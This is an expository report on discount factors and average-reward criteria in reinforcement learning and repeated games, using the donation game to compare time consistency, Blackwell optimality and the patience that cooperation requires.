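# Discounting future payoffs in agents that learn against other agents

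## Rewards over time, repeated games and learning agents

Discounting means giving a payoff less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe people who would rather have money now than next year. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, discounted reward is the most popular measure of success, according to Dewanto and Gallagher's *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). For an agent alone in a fixed environment, the discount determines how much it should sacrifice now for a later gain. When other agents are learning too, the discount also determines how much their reactions matter, because a reaction comes after the action that provoked it.

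The donation game shows the difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If a player cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. Each player therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets -1. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the game for any cost c and benefit b with b > c > 0.

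In a single round, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so it is always the better choice. If the two players meet repeatedly and the partner has cooperated so far, defecting yields 3 this round instead of 2. Whether the player loses by it overall depends on how the partner reacts and how much later rounds count. If the partner keeps cooperating regardless, the player loses nothing. If the partner defects forever after, the player loses 2 in every later round. This far outweighs the gain for a player that weighs all rounds equally, but doesn't matter to a myopic player, which counts only the present round.

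In a repeated game, the same players play a one-round game, called the stage game, over and over, with memory of past play. A policy gives the probability of each action for each history of play. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is a policy, and so is unconditional defection. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that players whose policies ignore the history can sustain only an equilibrium of the stage game (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone). In the donation game, that equilibrium is mutual defection, however patient the players are.

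Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, define a learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to the parameters of a policy, so it takes the history of play and returns the policy to use next. They also distinguish two games. The agents play the base game, here the repeated donation game. The people or firms behind them, whom Clifton and Riché call principals, play a learning game, in which their only move is to choose which algorithm to deploy. In this report, a "designer" is a person or firm that builds, trains or deploys an agent and whose interests the agent should serve. A designer and its agent may add up payoffs differently.

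### Three ways to add up payoffs

Write r₀ for the payoff in the present round, r₁ for the payoff in the next, and so on. If chance enters, each r is an expected payoff. The total reward over T rounds is the plain sum:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)

This works for any fixed T. For endless play it usually breaks down, since a payoff of 2 in every round and a payoff of 1 in every round both add up to infinity. Two repairs are standard. The long-run average reward divides by the number of rounds and lets that number grow:

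the limit, as T → ∞, of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)) / T

The discounted value keeps the sum but shrinks each term by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, once for every round of delay:

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

The factor 1 − γ in front puts the result on the scale of a single round, so a reward of 2 in every round has a discounted value of 2. Many authors leave it out. This doesn't change how policies rank, because for a given γ the factor multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) extends the average and the discounted sum to several agents. The formulas look the same, but each agent's value now depends on every agent's policy.

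Two payoff streams from the donation game are enough to distinguish the criteria. In the "early" stream, a player exploits a cooperating partner once and both defect from then on, so the player receives 3 and then 0 in every later round. In the "late" stream, both players defect in the first round, cooperate for the next two, and defect from then on, so the player receives 0, 2, 2, and then 0 in every later round.

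| Criterion | Early stream | Late stream | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 2 rounds | 3 | 2 | early |
| Total over 3 rounds | 3 | 4 | late |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | early |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.34 | late |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 | equal |

Which stream has the higher total depends on where the counting stops. With discounting, the late stream ranks higher once γ exceeds about 0.82, where 2γ + 2γ² equals 3. The average ranks the two streams equally, and would do so even if the late one held a million rounds of cooperation before the relapse. Rubinstein (1979) identified this disregard for any finite stretch of time as the criterion's drawback. If the late stream's 2s went on forever, its average would be 2 against the early stream's 0, and its discounted value, 2γ, would exceed the early stream's 3(1 − γ) once γ passed 0.6.

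As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a fixed policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, approaches its average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher set out this relation for finite decision problems. In the table, the late stream has a strictly higher value at every γ between 0.82 and 1, but the difference disappears in the limit.

### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 rounds, because the weights add up to the same total as ten undiscounted rounds. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 rounds, and with γ = 0.5 it is two. A myopic agent, with γ = 0, has a horizon of one round.

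The effective horizon is a loose rule of thumb. A share γⁿ of the total weight lies beyond the first n rounds, so at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the weight still falls after round ten. Dewanto and Gallagher make the question exact by asking how many rounds one must include to keep the neglected remainder below a chosen error. In the donation game, where no payoff exceeds 3 in size, keeping the remainder below 1% of that bound requires γⁿ ≤ 0.01, which takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. If small effects matter, the rounds that count for a discounted agent therefore extend to several times its effective horizon. Much of what follows retaliation or forgiveness in a long relationship consists of small effects that repeat.

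### What the discount factor stands for

The same symbol does three different jobs, and texts do not always say which they mean.

In economics, γ represents a preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this reading to Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from two assumptions. The first is impatience, which means preferring the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards. The second is stationarity, which means that a choice between two dated rewards depends on the time between them and not on the dates themselves. Together, these assumptions imply that the weight on future rewards falls by the same factor, γ, every round. Such a γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per round, or about 11% at γ = 0.9. This model describes people only approximately. According to experiments cited in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), humans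 and animals often discount hyperbolically, with weights that fall more slowly at long delays.

A second reading involves no impatience at all. Suppose that after every round play goes on with probability q and otherwise stops for good. Play then reaches the round at delay t with probability qᵗ, and the expected total reward is

r₀ + qr₁ + q²r₂ + q³r₃ + …

This is the discounted sum again, with q in place of γ. If a game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player that cares about all rounds equally will rank policies exactly as a player with γ = 0.9 would in an endless game. Dewanto and Gallagher add the condition that the chance of ending must not depend on what the agent does. If an operator is more likely to shut a robot down after bad behaviour, q depends on the robot's behaviour and can't be treated as constant.

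When a player is impatient and the game might also end after any round, the two discounts multiply. A payoff at delay t has weight γᵗ from impatience and arrives with probability qᵗ, so its overall weight is (γq)ᵗ, and the player behaves as if it had a single discount factor γq. With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the product is 0.855. This gives an effective horizon of about 7 rounds, compared with 20 from impatience alone and 10 from the risk of ending alone. An observer who sees only the player's choices can infer γq, but not γ and q separately.

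The third use of γ is to make learning easier, and engineers often discount for this reason in problems where nobody is impatient and nothing ends at random. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and list its benefits. It keeps infinite sums finite and makes the standard procedure for computing values converge, because each pass multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate estimates by at most γ. In the worst case, halving an error takes 7 passes at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Discounting also reduces the noise in estimates made from samples of play, but it introduces a bias, since the agent is no longer estimating the reward its designer cares about. In their test with Q-learning, a high γ slowed convergence and a low γ produced policies that were worse in the long run.

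The three readings give the same formula but can call for opposite responses. An agent that ignores distant payoffs is doing what the designer wants if γ is the designer's preference, but is making an error the designer introduced if γ is a training convenience. Garrido-Merchán finds the same split between disciplines. Game theorists read γ as patience and ask which outcomes it can sustain, while reinforcement learning researchers read it as a parameter of the return and ask where the algorithm ends up.

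### Q-learning and policy gradients

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. For each situation s and action a, the entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted sum of payoffs from taking a now and choosing well afterwards. After each experience the learner moves the entry a small step, of size α, towards the payoff r it has just received plus γ times the best entry for the situation s′ in which it now finds itself:

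Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest entry for its current situation, but occasionally tries one at random. In the donation game, the situation can be the pair of moves in the last round. If mutual cooperation continues and cooperating remains the highest-rated action, its entry settles at 20 when γ = 0.9, because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. (The update omits the factor 1 − γ; including it would give 2 instead of 20.) With γ = 0, the entry would estimate only the immediate payoff. Bowling and Veloso classify Q-learning as a best-response learner, meaning that it looks for whatever earns most against the others' present behaviour.

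Policy-gradient learning directly adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, shifting them a little at each update in the direction that raises the learner's expected return fastest. The plain form computes that direction with the other agents' parameters held fixed. In one round of the donation game, if the learner cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability p′, the learner's expected payoff is 3p′ − p. This falls by 1 for each unit of p, so every update pushes p towards 0 whatever the partner does. In repeated play, a partner that responds to the learner's past moves can add a term to the gradient that favours cooperation, and the size of that term depends on γ. The actor–critic methods that Geng and colleagues study combine a policy that chooses the actions with a learned estimate of future payoffs that guides the policy's updates.

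Both methods treat the other player as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán states that this is valid only when the others' behaviour is fixed, so it fails when they are learning too.

### Rounds and policy updates

A learning agent therefore operates on two timescales, rounds of play and policy updates (changes in how the agent plays). Updates are usually much less frequent than rounds, since learners commonly collect a batch of rounds before they change anything. A tit-for-tat player retaliates one round after a defection, while a partner that is gradually learning to stop cooperating does so over successive policy updates.

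Suppose that 1,000 rounds pass between policy updates. The partner currently cooperates unconditionally, but if the learner exploits it throughout the batch, it will switch to permanent defection at its next update. Exploitation then yields 3 per round for 1,000 rounds and 0 afterwards, while cooperation yields 2 per round forever. Suppose also that the learner foresees all of this perfectly and discounts by 0.99 per round. The partner's reaction comes 1,000 rounds later, so it is weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. As discounted averages per round, exploitation is worth almost exactly 3 and cooperation 2, so the learner's horizon of 100 rounds is too short for the reaction to affect its choice. If the learner instead discounts by 0.9 per policy update and counts the average payoff within each batch, exploitation is worth (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.3 and cooperation is still worth 2. A per-round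 discount would have to be γ ≈ 0.9999 to give the next batch the same weight.

Most learners do not foresee their partner's reaction. If a learner evaluates its policies while treating its partner as a fixed unconditional cooperator, it calculates that exploitation earns 3 in every round and beats cooperation at every γ, however close to 1. Making the learner more patient over rounds therefore does not correct for leaving the partner's learning out of the calculation.

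Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, put the discount on the slower clock. Let x stand for the policies of all the players, f(x) for a player's expected return while those policies are in force, and x′ for the policies after everyone's next update. Their "meta-value" is

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′)

so the learner climbs towards policies with good prospects over the whole course of learning. In a repeated game f(x) may itself be a discounted sum over rounds, and the agent then has two discount factors that have no need to agree. The slower clock has its own form of short-sightedness. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) concerns a single learner, with an outer agent that picks the size of each policy update. A discount factor over updates gives that outer agent an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) updates, and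 a low one can make it take quick improvements that lead to a dead end, where more cautious steps would have reached a better final policy.

Further training can also undo cooperation that looks secure when the agents play the repeated game. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, continued training policies that they had already verified as cooperative and tested frozen copies at intervals. They counted cooperation as lost after five failed tests in a row. In some runs they multiplied all training rewards by a positive constant, which leaves every incentive in the game unchanged, including the patience that cooperation requires. Larger constants nevertheless made the loss of cooperation more likely in one design, in which errors in the payoff estimate also changed the part of the network that chooses actions. Preventing the errors from changing that part largely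 prevented the loss in the main experiments. Under other optimiser settings, however, either every design kept cooperating or cooperation failed even without a learned payoff estimate.

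## Discounted or average reward: what each criterion recommends

Theorists disagree about how to add up payoffs even for a single decision-maker whose environment does not learn. Those who discount by a constant factor γ mostly argue that it keeps plans consistent over time, while those who prefer the long-run average mostly object that nobody knows which γ to choose.

### Constant discounting and time consistency

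Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, modeled a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. He found that the person will generally abandon the plan that seemed best at the start, even if everything turns out as expected.

For example, suppose an agent weights payoffs by the hyperbolic factor 1/(1 + delay) and chooses between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 12.

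| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/13 ≈ 1.15 | 15 |
| Day 7 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | tie |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 | 10 |

On day 0, the person plans to wait for the payoff of 15 on day 12 rather than take the 10 on day 10, because payoffs 10 and 12 days away get nearly the same weight. After day 7, the person prefers the 10, despite learning nothing new. With a constant discount factor γ, the 15 is worth 1.5γ² times as much as the 10 on every day up to day 10, so the person's preference never changes. The person waits if γ exceeds about 0.82 and takes the 10 if γ is lower.

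Strotz proved that if weights depend only on delay, a constant discount factor is the only scheme under which a plan remains the best one as time passes. The best way to divide consumption between two future dates depends on their relative weight, so that relative weight must stay the same as both dates draw closer. If w(t) is the weight at delay t, then w(t + 1)/w(t) must be the same for every t. Calling that ratio γ and setting w(0) = 1 gives w(t) = γᵗ. In Strotz's illustration, a person with a constant factor divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether deciding in 1956 or in 1957.

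The proof assumes that weights depend on the delay, not the date. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, attaches the weights to dates instead. If day 10 permanently has weight 1/11 and day 12 has weight 1/13, a person on day 10 still compares 0.91 with 1.15 and still waits. Every scheme with fixed weights for dates is consistent. Hutter favours a weight of 1/k² for round k, which makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the whole discount function change with age and characterise which such functions are consistent. The drawback is that two agents with identical prospects may choose differently because one is older, which Koopmans's stationarity assumption rules out.

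It is also debatable whether plans should stay consistent. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in a person whose preferences shift as dates approach, as long as the person accounts for the coming conflict. Such a person can precommit, like Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up, or choose the best plan that their later self will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discount function is inconsistent.

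Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a properly forward-looking person must be inconsistent. In their view, such a person cares about overall well-being in each future period, not only about immediate satisfaction in that period. But tomorrow's well-being already includes concern for the day after. If a person weights well-being t days ahead by 0.45ᵗ, the day after tomorrow counts both directly and through tomorrow, so immediate satisfactions get weights of 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and so on. The weight falls by 55% over the first day and by 10% a day afterwards, a pattern that produces reversals.

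Human behaviour does not settle which criterion to use. Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments by Kirby and Herrnstein in which people prefer a smaller reward when it is immediate but a larger, later one when both are delayed. Building on a model of self-control, they explain this pattern with dynamically consistent preferences, so people's choices can reverse without a change in their underlying preferences.

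### Axioms for a constant discount factor

Koopmans's derivation of a constant γ also relies on assumptions less conspicuous than impatience and stationarity. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) reviews the objections to them. One is that the value of a payoff in one period does not depend on payoffs in others. This assumption excludes a player in the donation game who minds being exploited twice in a row more than twice as much as being exploited once. Much of the tradition also assumes that outcomes are certain and that utility is bounded over all conceivable streams of outcomes.

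Pitis starts instead from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a situation together with the policy the agent will follow from there. He assumes that these preferences do not depend on how the agent reached the situation; where the past does matter, one can make it part of the situation. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

- If the agent prefers one prospect to another, it does not also prefer the second to the first.
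- If it does not prefer A to B, or B to C, it does not prefer A to C.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
- If the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The other three concern time. First, the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from its current state. Second, it ranks plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after taking that action, which is the counterpart of Strotz's consistency. Third, as n grows, the value of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of following the first policy forever.

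From these axioms Pitis derives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where U(s, a, Π) is the utility of taking action a in situation s and following policy Π from the next situation, s′. The consistency axiom does most of the work. The utilities before and after the action rank the same gambles in the same order, so one must be a straight-line function of the other with a positive slope. The intercept is the reward R and the slope is the discount Γ. Nothing in the axioms makes the slope the same for every situation and action. It may even exceed 1 in places, provided that the distant future eventually loses its weight.

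Pitis's example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. The agent values staying on the high path forever at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and it also assigns values to plans that combine paths. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that match its values for the other plans give −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that no fixed γ avoids this reversal, even though the agent's preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

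A constant γ is therefore an extra assumption. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds an axiom about discounting, Temporal γ-Indifference, to four others. If the discount is always 1, this axiom amounts to requiring that rewards add up. Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein at least kept the discount from exceeding 1, by requiring utility to stay bounded even if an agent repeats the same step forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, such as repeating one opening move forever in chess, and that an agent needs no preferences about them.

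The extra assumption does little harm if the agent finds the best policy. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that preserve the best policy and its exact value. These rewards may still rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as on the cliff, and a learner that never finds the best policy has to choose among the inferior ones.

### Average reward and its two failures

The average-reward criterion does not require choosing γ. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, recommend it for tasks that go on indefinitely, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. In such a task the agent may never see its starting situation again, and they argue that it should aim to spend its time where rewards are high. Because the agent does not discount later rewards, it takes account of consequences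 however long they take to arrive.

The case for average reward assumes that only the long run matters. Suppose that a player in the donation game must let a partner exploit it for n rounds, at −1 each, before the two cooperate permanently at 2 each. The average reward is 2 for every n, so the player would accept a million rounds of exploitation over permanent mutual defection at 0. The discounted value is 3γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99 this is positive only up to n = 109, so a discounting player would refuse a longer wait. A million bad rounds may be worth accepting for a player that lives forever. But any actual player stops at some point, and it may spend its whole life in the rounds of exploitation that the average ignores.

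Hutter describes a second failure. An agent receives nothing while it waits, and a single payoff of (k − 1)/k if it first acts in round k, so acting in round 2 gives 1/2 and acting in round 3 gives 2/3. If the agent maximises its total payoff over m rounds, or equivalently its average, it acts in round m. As m grows, the agent waits longer, and in the limit it waits forever and receives nothing, although it could have had a payoff as close to 1 as it liked. The long-run average doesn't distinguish between the agent's choices, because a single payoff leaves it at 0 whatever the agent does. If acting in round k instead gave (k − 1)/k in every later round, starting later would always give a higher long-run average, so no starting round would be best.

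Looking a fixed number of rounds ahead also fails. An agent that considers only the present round and the next will wait, because waiting one more round yields k/(k + 1), which is more than the (k − 1)/k available now. It makes the same comparison every round, so it keeps waiting. This is a case of Strotz's inconsistency, because the agent gives full weight to payoffs 0 or 1 rounds away and none to later ones.

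A discounting agent does collect. It waits from round k to round k + 1 only if γ exceeds 1 − 1/k². At γ = 0.9 it acts in round 4 and receives 0.75, and at γ = 0.999 it acts in round 32 and receives about 0.97. But as γ approaches 1, the round in which it acts also gets later without limit. Hutter objects that one must therefore fix γ below 1 in advance, with no guidance on what value to choose, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

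### When average and discounted values agree

Hutter also asks when the two criteria assign the same value to a stream of rewards. Let w_k be the weight attached to round k and W_k the total weight of round k and all later rounds. The discounted value of the future as seen from round k is then

V_k = (w_k r_k + w_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / W_k

In "General Discounting versus Average Reward", Marcus Hutter assumes that rewards are bounded and that the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum. He compares the average reward over the first m rounds with V_k, the weighted average of rewards from round k onward. His main theorem is that if the first converges as m grows and the second converges as k grows, they have the same limit. This holds for any environment and does not require a discount factor γ that approaches 1.

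Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on the effective horizon at round k, measured as W_k/w_k, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. It is 1/(1 − γ) in every round for a constant γ, and k + 1 for weights of 1/(k(k + 1)).

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, a settled average guarantees a settled discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to k, a settled discounted value guarantees a settled average.

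Weights of about 1/k² satisfy both conditions, so under them each limit exists exactly when the other does. A constant γ satisfies only the condition in the second item. Suppose two players in the donation game take turns exploiting each other, so one of them receives 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. Its average reward is 1. At γ = 0.9, its discounted value is about 1.11 before a round in which it exploits and 0.89 before a round in which it is exploited, and it keeps alternating between these two values forever.

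Longer cycles make the difference larger. If the players cooperate for one round, defect for two, cooperate for three, and so on, the average reward again settles at 1. With a constant γ, however, the value swings between nearly 2 at the start of a long cooperative run and nearly 0 at the start of a long run of defection, because these runs extend beyond the agent's horizon. With 1/(k(k + 1)) weights, the horizon grows to cover many runs and the value settles at 1. If each run is instead twice as long as the last, even the average keeps moving between about 2/3 and 4/3, although the value still settles at 1 under weights whose horizon grows faster than k.

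Hutter's theorem compares the discounted and average values of a given payoff stream late in the agent's life. It does not imply that an agent choosing at the start would pick the same policy under both criteria, because early payoffs can affect that choice but do not affect either limit.

### Averaging discounted values over the situations visited

In the turn-taking example, the player spends half its rounds in each position, and the mean of the two discounted values, 1.11 and 0.89, is 1, the average reward. This is true in general. Let d(s) be the long-run share of rounds that a policy spends in situation s, let V(s) be its discounted value from there, scaled by 1 − γ as before, and let r̄ be its average reward. Then, for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1,

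the sum over all s of d(s) × V(s) = r̄

This is because, if the starting situation is drawn at random with probabilities d(s), the situation in every later round under the same policy also has probabilities d(s). The expected reward in each round is then r̄. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the discounted value is also r̄. This result requires a fixed environment, and a partner who is learning changes the environment.

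If policies are scored by averaging discounted values over situations, weighted by how often the policy visits each one, the ranking is exactly the same as under average reward, even at γ = 0. Naik and colleagues warn that γ can still matter. Q-learning and similar methods choose the action with the highest discounted value in the present situation, without this weighting. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 after five steps. If both return the agent to the same choice equally soon, the slower action has twice the average reward. But an agent that compares discounted values in the present situation takes the immediate reward whenever γ is below about 0.87.

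### Discounting with function approximation

Naik and colleagues' main objection concerns agents that can't represent every policy. With function approximation, a learner describes its policy with a limited set of parameters, such as those of a neural network, instead of keeping a separate entry for each situation. Under discounting, a policy is ordinarily optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy in every situation. Some policy always meets this standard if the agent can represent all policies, but otherwise each available policy may be better in some situations and worse in others, so "the best available policy" has no definite meaning.

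In one version of the donation game, some partners cooperate unconditionally, and others cooperate until the player defects and then defect forever. A player that cannot tell them apart must treat both alike. At γ = 0.9, always cooperating yields 2 with either kind of partner, while always defecting yields 3 with an unconditional cooperator and 0.3 with a retaliator. No single policy is best against both, so the ranking of these two depends on how much weight each kind of partner gets. If a share x of partners retaliate, cooperating has an expected value of 2 and defecting 3 − 2.7x, so cooperating is better once x exceeds about 0.37.

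A discounted objective with function approximation therefore needs such weights, and Naik and colleagues consider how to choose them. Weighting situations by how often the agent starts in them, they argue, gives too much importance to the beginning of a task that never ends. Weighting them by how often the policy visits them turns the objective into average reward, as the identity above shows. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward. They conclude that average reward is the proper objective for continuing tasks, although discounting may still be useful inside an algorithm.

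The argument against discounting is weaker for repeated games that have a definite first round. The discounted value from that round ranks all policies, including those the agent cannot represent. When γ stands for impatience or for the chance that the game continues, the early rounds matter more, so the extra weight on them is not a distortion. The argument applies fully to a long-lived agent whose γ is only a training convenience.

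### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some threshold below 1 such that the policy maximises discounted value at every γ from the threshold up to 1. The criterion does not depend on a particular γ, but it still pays attention to early payoffs. Dewanto and Gallagher explain this with an expansion of the unscaled discounted value near γ = 1:

average reward / (1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0

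The bias measures what a policy gains or loses on the way to its long-run average. As γ approaches 1, the first term dominates, so a Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward. Policies with the same average are ranked by bias, and those with the same bias are ranked by the smaller terms. The early and late payoff streams from the previous section both have an average of 0, but their biases are 3 and 4 (their plain totals), so the late stream is better by Blackwell's standard. These further comparisons matter most in tasks that end, because every policy there has an average reward of 0.

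Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process (MDP) has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. A finite MDP is a fixed environment with finitely many situations and actions, in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain why such a policy exists in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*. Each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or cross only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing below 1, and the policy that is best just after it remains best as γ approaches 1.

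Solving the problem at one high γ may not give a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options. Option A pays 1 at once, B pays 0, 6 and −8 in successive rounds, and C pays 0, 8/3 and −16/9. A is best up to γ = 1/4, B between 1/4 and 1/2, and A again from 1/2 onwards, which makes A Blackwell-optimal. But C ties with A at exactly γ = 3/4, so a program solving the problem at that value could return C. The lowest threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this higher threshold the Blackwell discount factor and note that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference between the two thresholds.

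Naik and colleagues also object to using a high γ as a substitute for average reward, because nobody knows in advance how high γ must be and most algorithms become unstable as it nears 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik answer the first point in principle, with a formula for a value of γ that is always sufficient. The formula uses only the number of situations, the size of the rewards and the precision with which rewards and probabilities are stated.

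The formula is of little practical help. A player facing tit-for-tat in the donation game has only two situations to consider, depending on whether the partner is about to cooperate or defect. For this problem, the formula gives a γ with an effective horizon of about 670 million rounds, but any γ above 1/3 makes permanent cooperation the only optimal policy. Linear programming can handle the formula's values of γ in polynomial time, but it requires the exact probabilities and rewards, which a learner does not have. Dewanto and Gallagher add that when γ is too close to 1, rounding errors can hide the smaller terms that distinguish a Blackwell-optimal policy from one that only maximizes average reward.

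Outside finite problems, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. In Hutter's waiting problem, acting in round k stops being best once γ exceeds 1 − 1/k², and waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1. Blackwell's theorem does not apply because the payoff depends on the round, which makes each round a new situation. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives a counterexample with finitely many situations, where the agent must plan for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so the better action keeps changing, although both are optimal under the average-reward criterion. Grand-Clément and Petrik's existence result extends to worst-case planning when the uncertainty is separate for each situation and action and the set of possible probabilities has finitely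 many corners. In repeated games, the corresponding idea is a Blackwell equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every γ close enough to 1.

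## How much patience cooperation requires in a repeated game

Suppose two players of the donation game know its payoffs, see every move and share a discount factor γ. They have nothing to learn, so each compares the immediate gain from defecting with the discounted loss from the other player's response.

### Permanent punishment

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P for each player's payoff when both defect. In the running game, T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round.

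If both play grim trigger, each receives R in every round, which has a discounted value of R. A player that defects receives T once and then P forever, because its partner never cooperates again and the best reply to defection is to defect. Cooperating is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP

which rearranges to

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running game the threshold is 1/3. For a donation game with cost c and benefit b, Geng and colleagues give a threshold of c/b, so cooperation requires less patience when the cost is small relative to the benefit.

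The threat is also credible, because once punishment begins, each player expects the other to defect and so does best by defecting too. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating from its strategy after any possible history, including histories that the strategies never produce.

No strategy can sustain cooperation if γ is below 1/3. Let M be the largest discounted amount of cooperation that either player can give in any equilibrium, counting each round of cooperation as 1 before discounting. A player that cooperates now must gain at least as much from its partner's cooperation in later rounds as it loses by cooperating now and later. That gain is at most 3γM. So M can't exceed 3γM, and if γ is below 1/3, M must be 0.

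Cooperation therefore becomes possible abruptly. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows the same jump in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting is always better for the individual but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The donation game is one example. With the paper's payoffs, the threshold is 1/2. Below it, players defect in every round of every equilibrium, and at exactly 1/2 many other equilibria appear.

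### Shorter punishments

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a single round. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. If both players use it and one of them defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

Defecting once against this strategy yields 3 and then 0, while cooperating yields 2 in both rounds. The payoffs are the same from the third round on. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if 2 + 2γ ≥ 3, so the threshold for γ is 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − P), or c/(b − c) in the donation game. Defecting in every round has the same threshold. Its payoffs alternate between 3 and 0, for a discounted value of 3/(1 + γ), which exceeds the 2 from cooperating exactly when γ is below 1/2.

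Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patience than grim trigger because its punishment is milder. Defecting once gains 1 against either strategy, but the player then loses 2 in every later round against grim trigger and in only one later round against win-stay, lose-shift. If γ is too low, that single loss is worth less than the gain once it is discounted. At γ = 0.4, cooperating has a discounted value of 2 against either strategy, while defecting in every round is worth 1.8 against grim trigger and about 2.14 against win-stay, lose-shift.

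Extending punishment beyond the first few rounds adds little deterrence. If both players defect for k rounds after a deviation and then resume cooperating, cooperation can be sustained when 2(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ) ≥ 1. The minimum γ is 0.5 for one round of punishment, about 0.37 for two and about 0.34 for three, close to the 1/3 required when punishment is permanent.

A short punishment is worth the extra patience it requires if players make mistakes. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good, so at any error rate above zero the long-run average reward of two players who intend to cooperate is 0. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an accidental defection gives the players 3 and −1, the next round gives both 0, and then they return to 2 each. The accident reduces their combined payoff by 6.

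Tit-for-tat also retaliates for one round, but its threshold in the donation game is 1/3. A player that defects once and then cooperates again receives −1 while its partner retaliates, so it loses 3 in that round rather than 2. These thresholds depend on the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma, T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0. Cooperation there requires γ of at least 1/2 under grim trigger and at least 2/3 under tit-for-tat.

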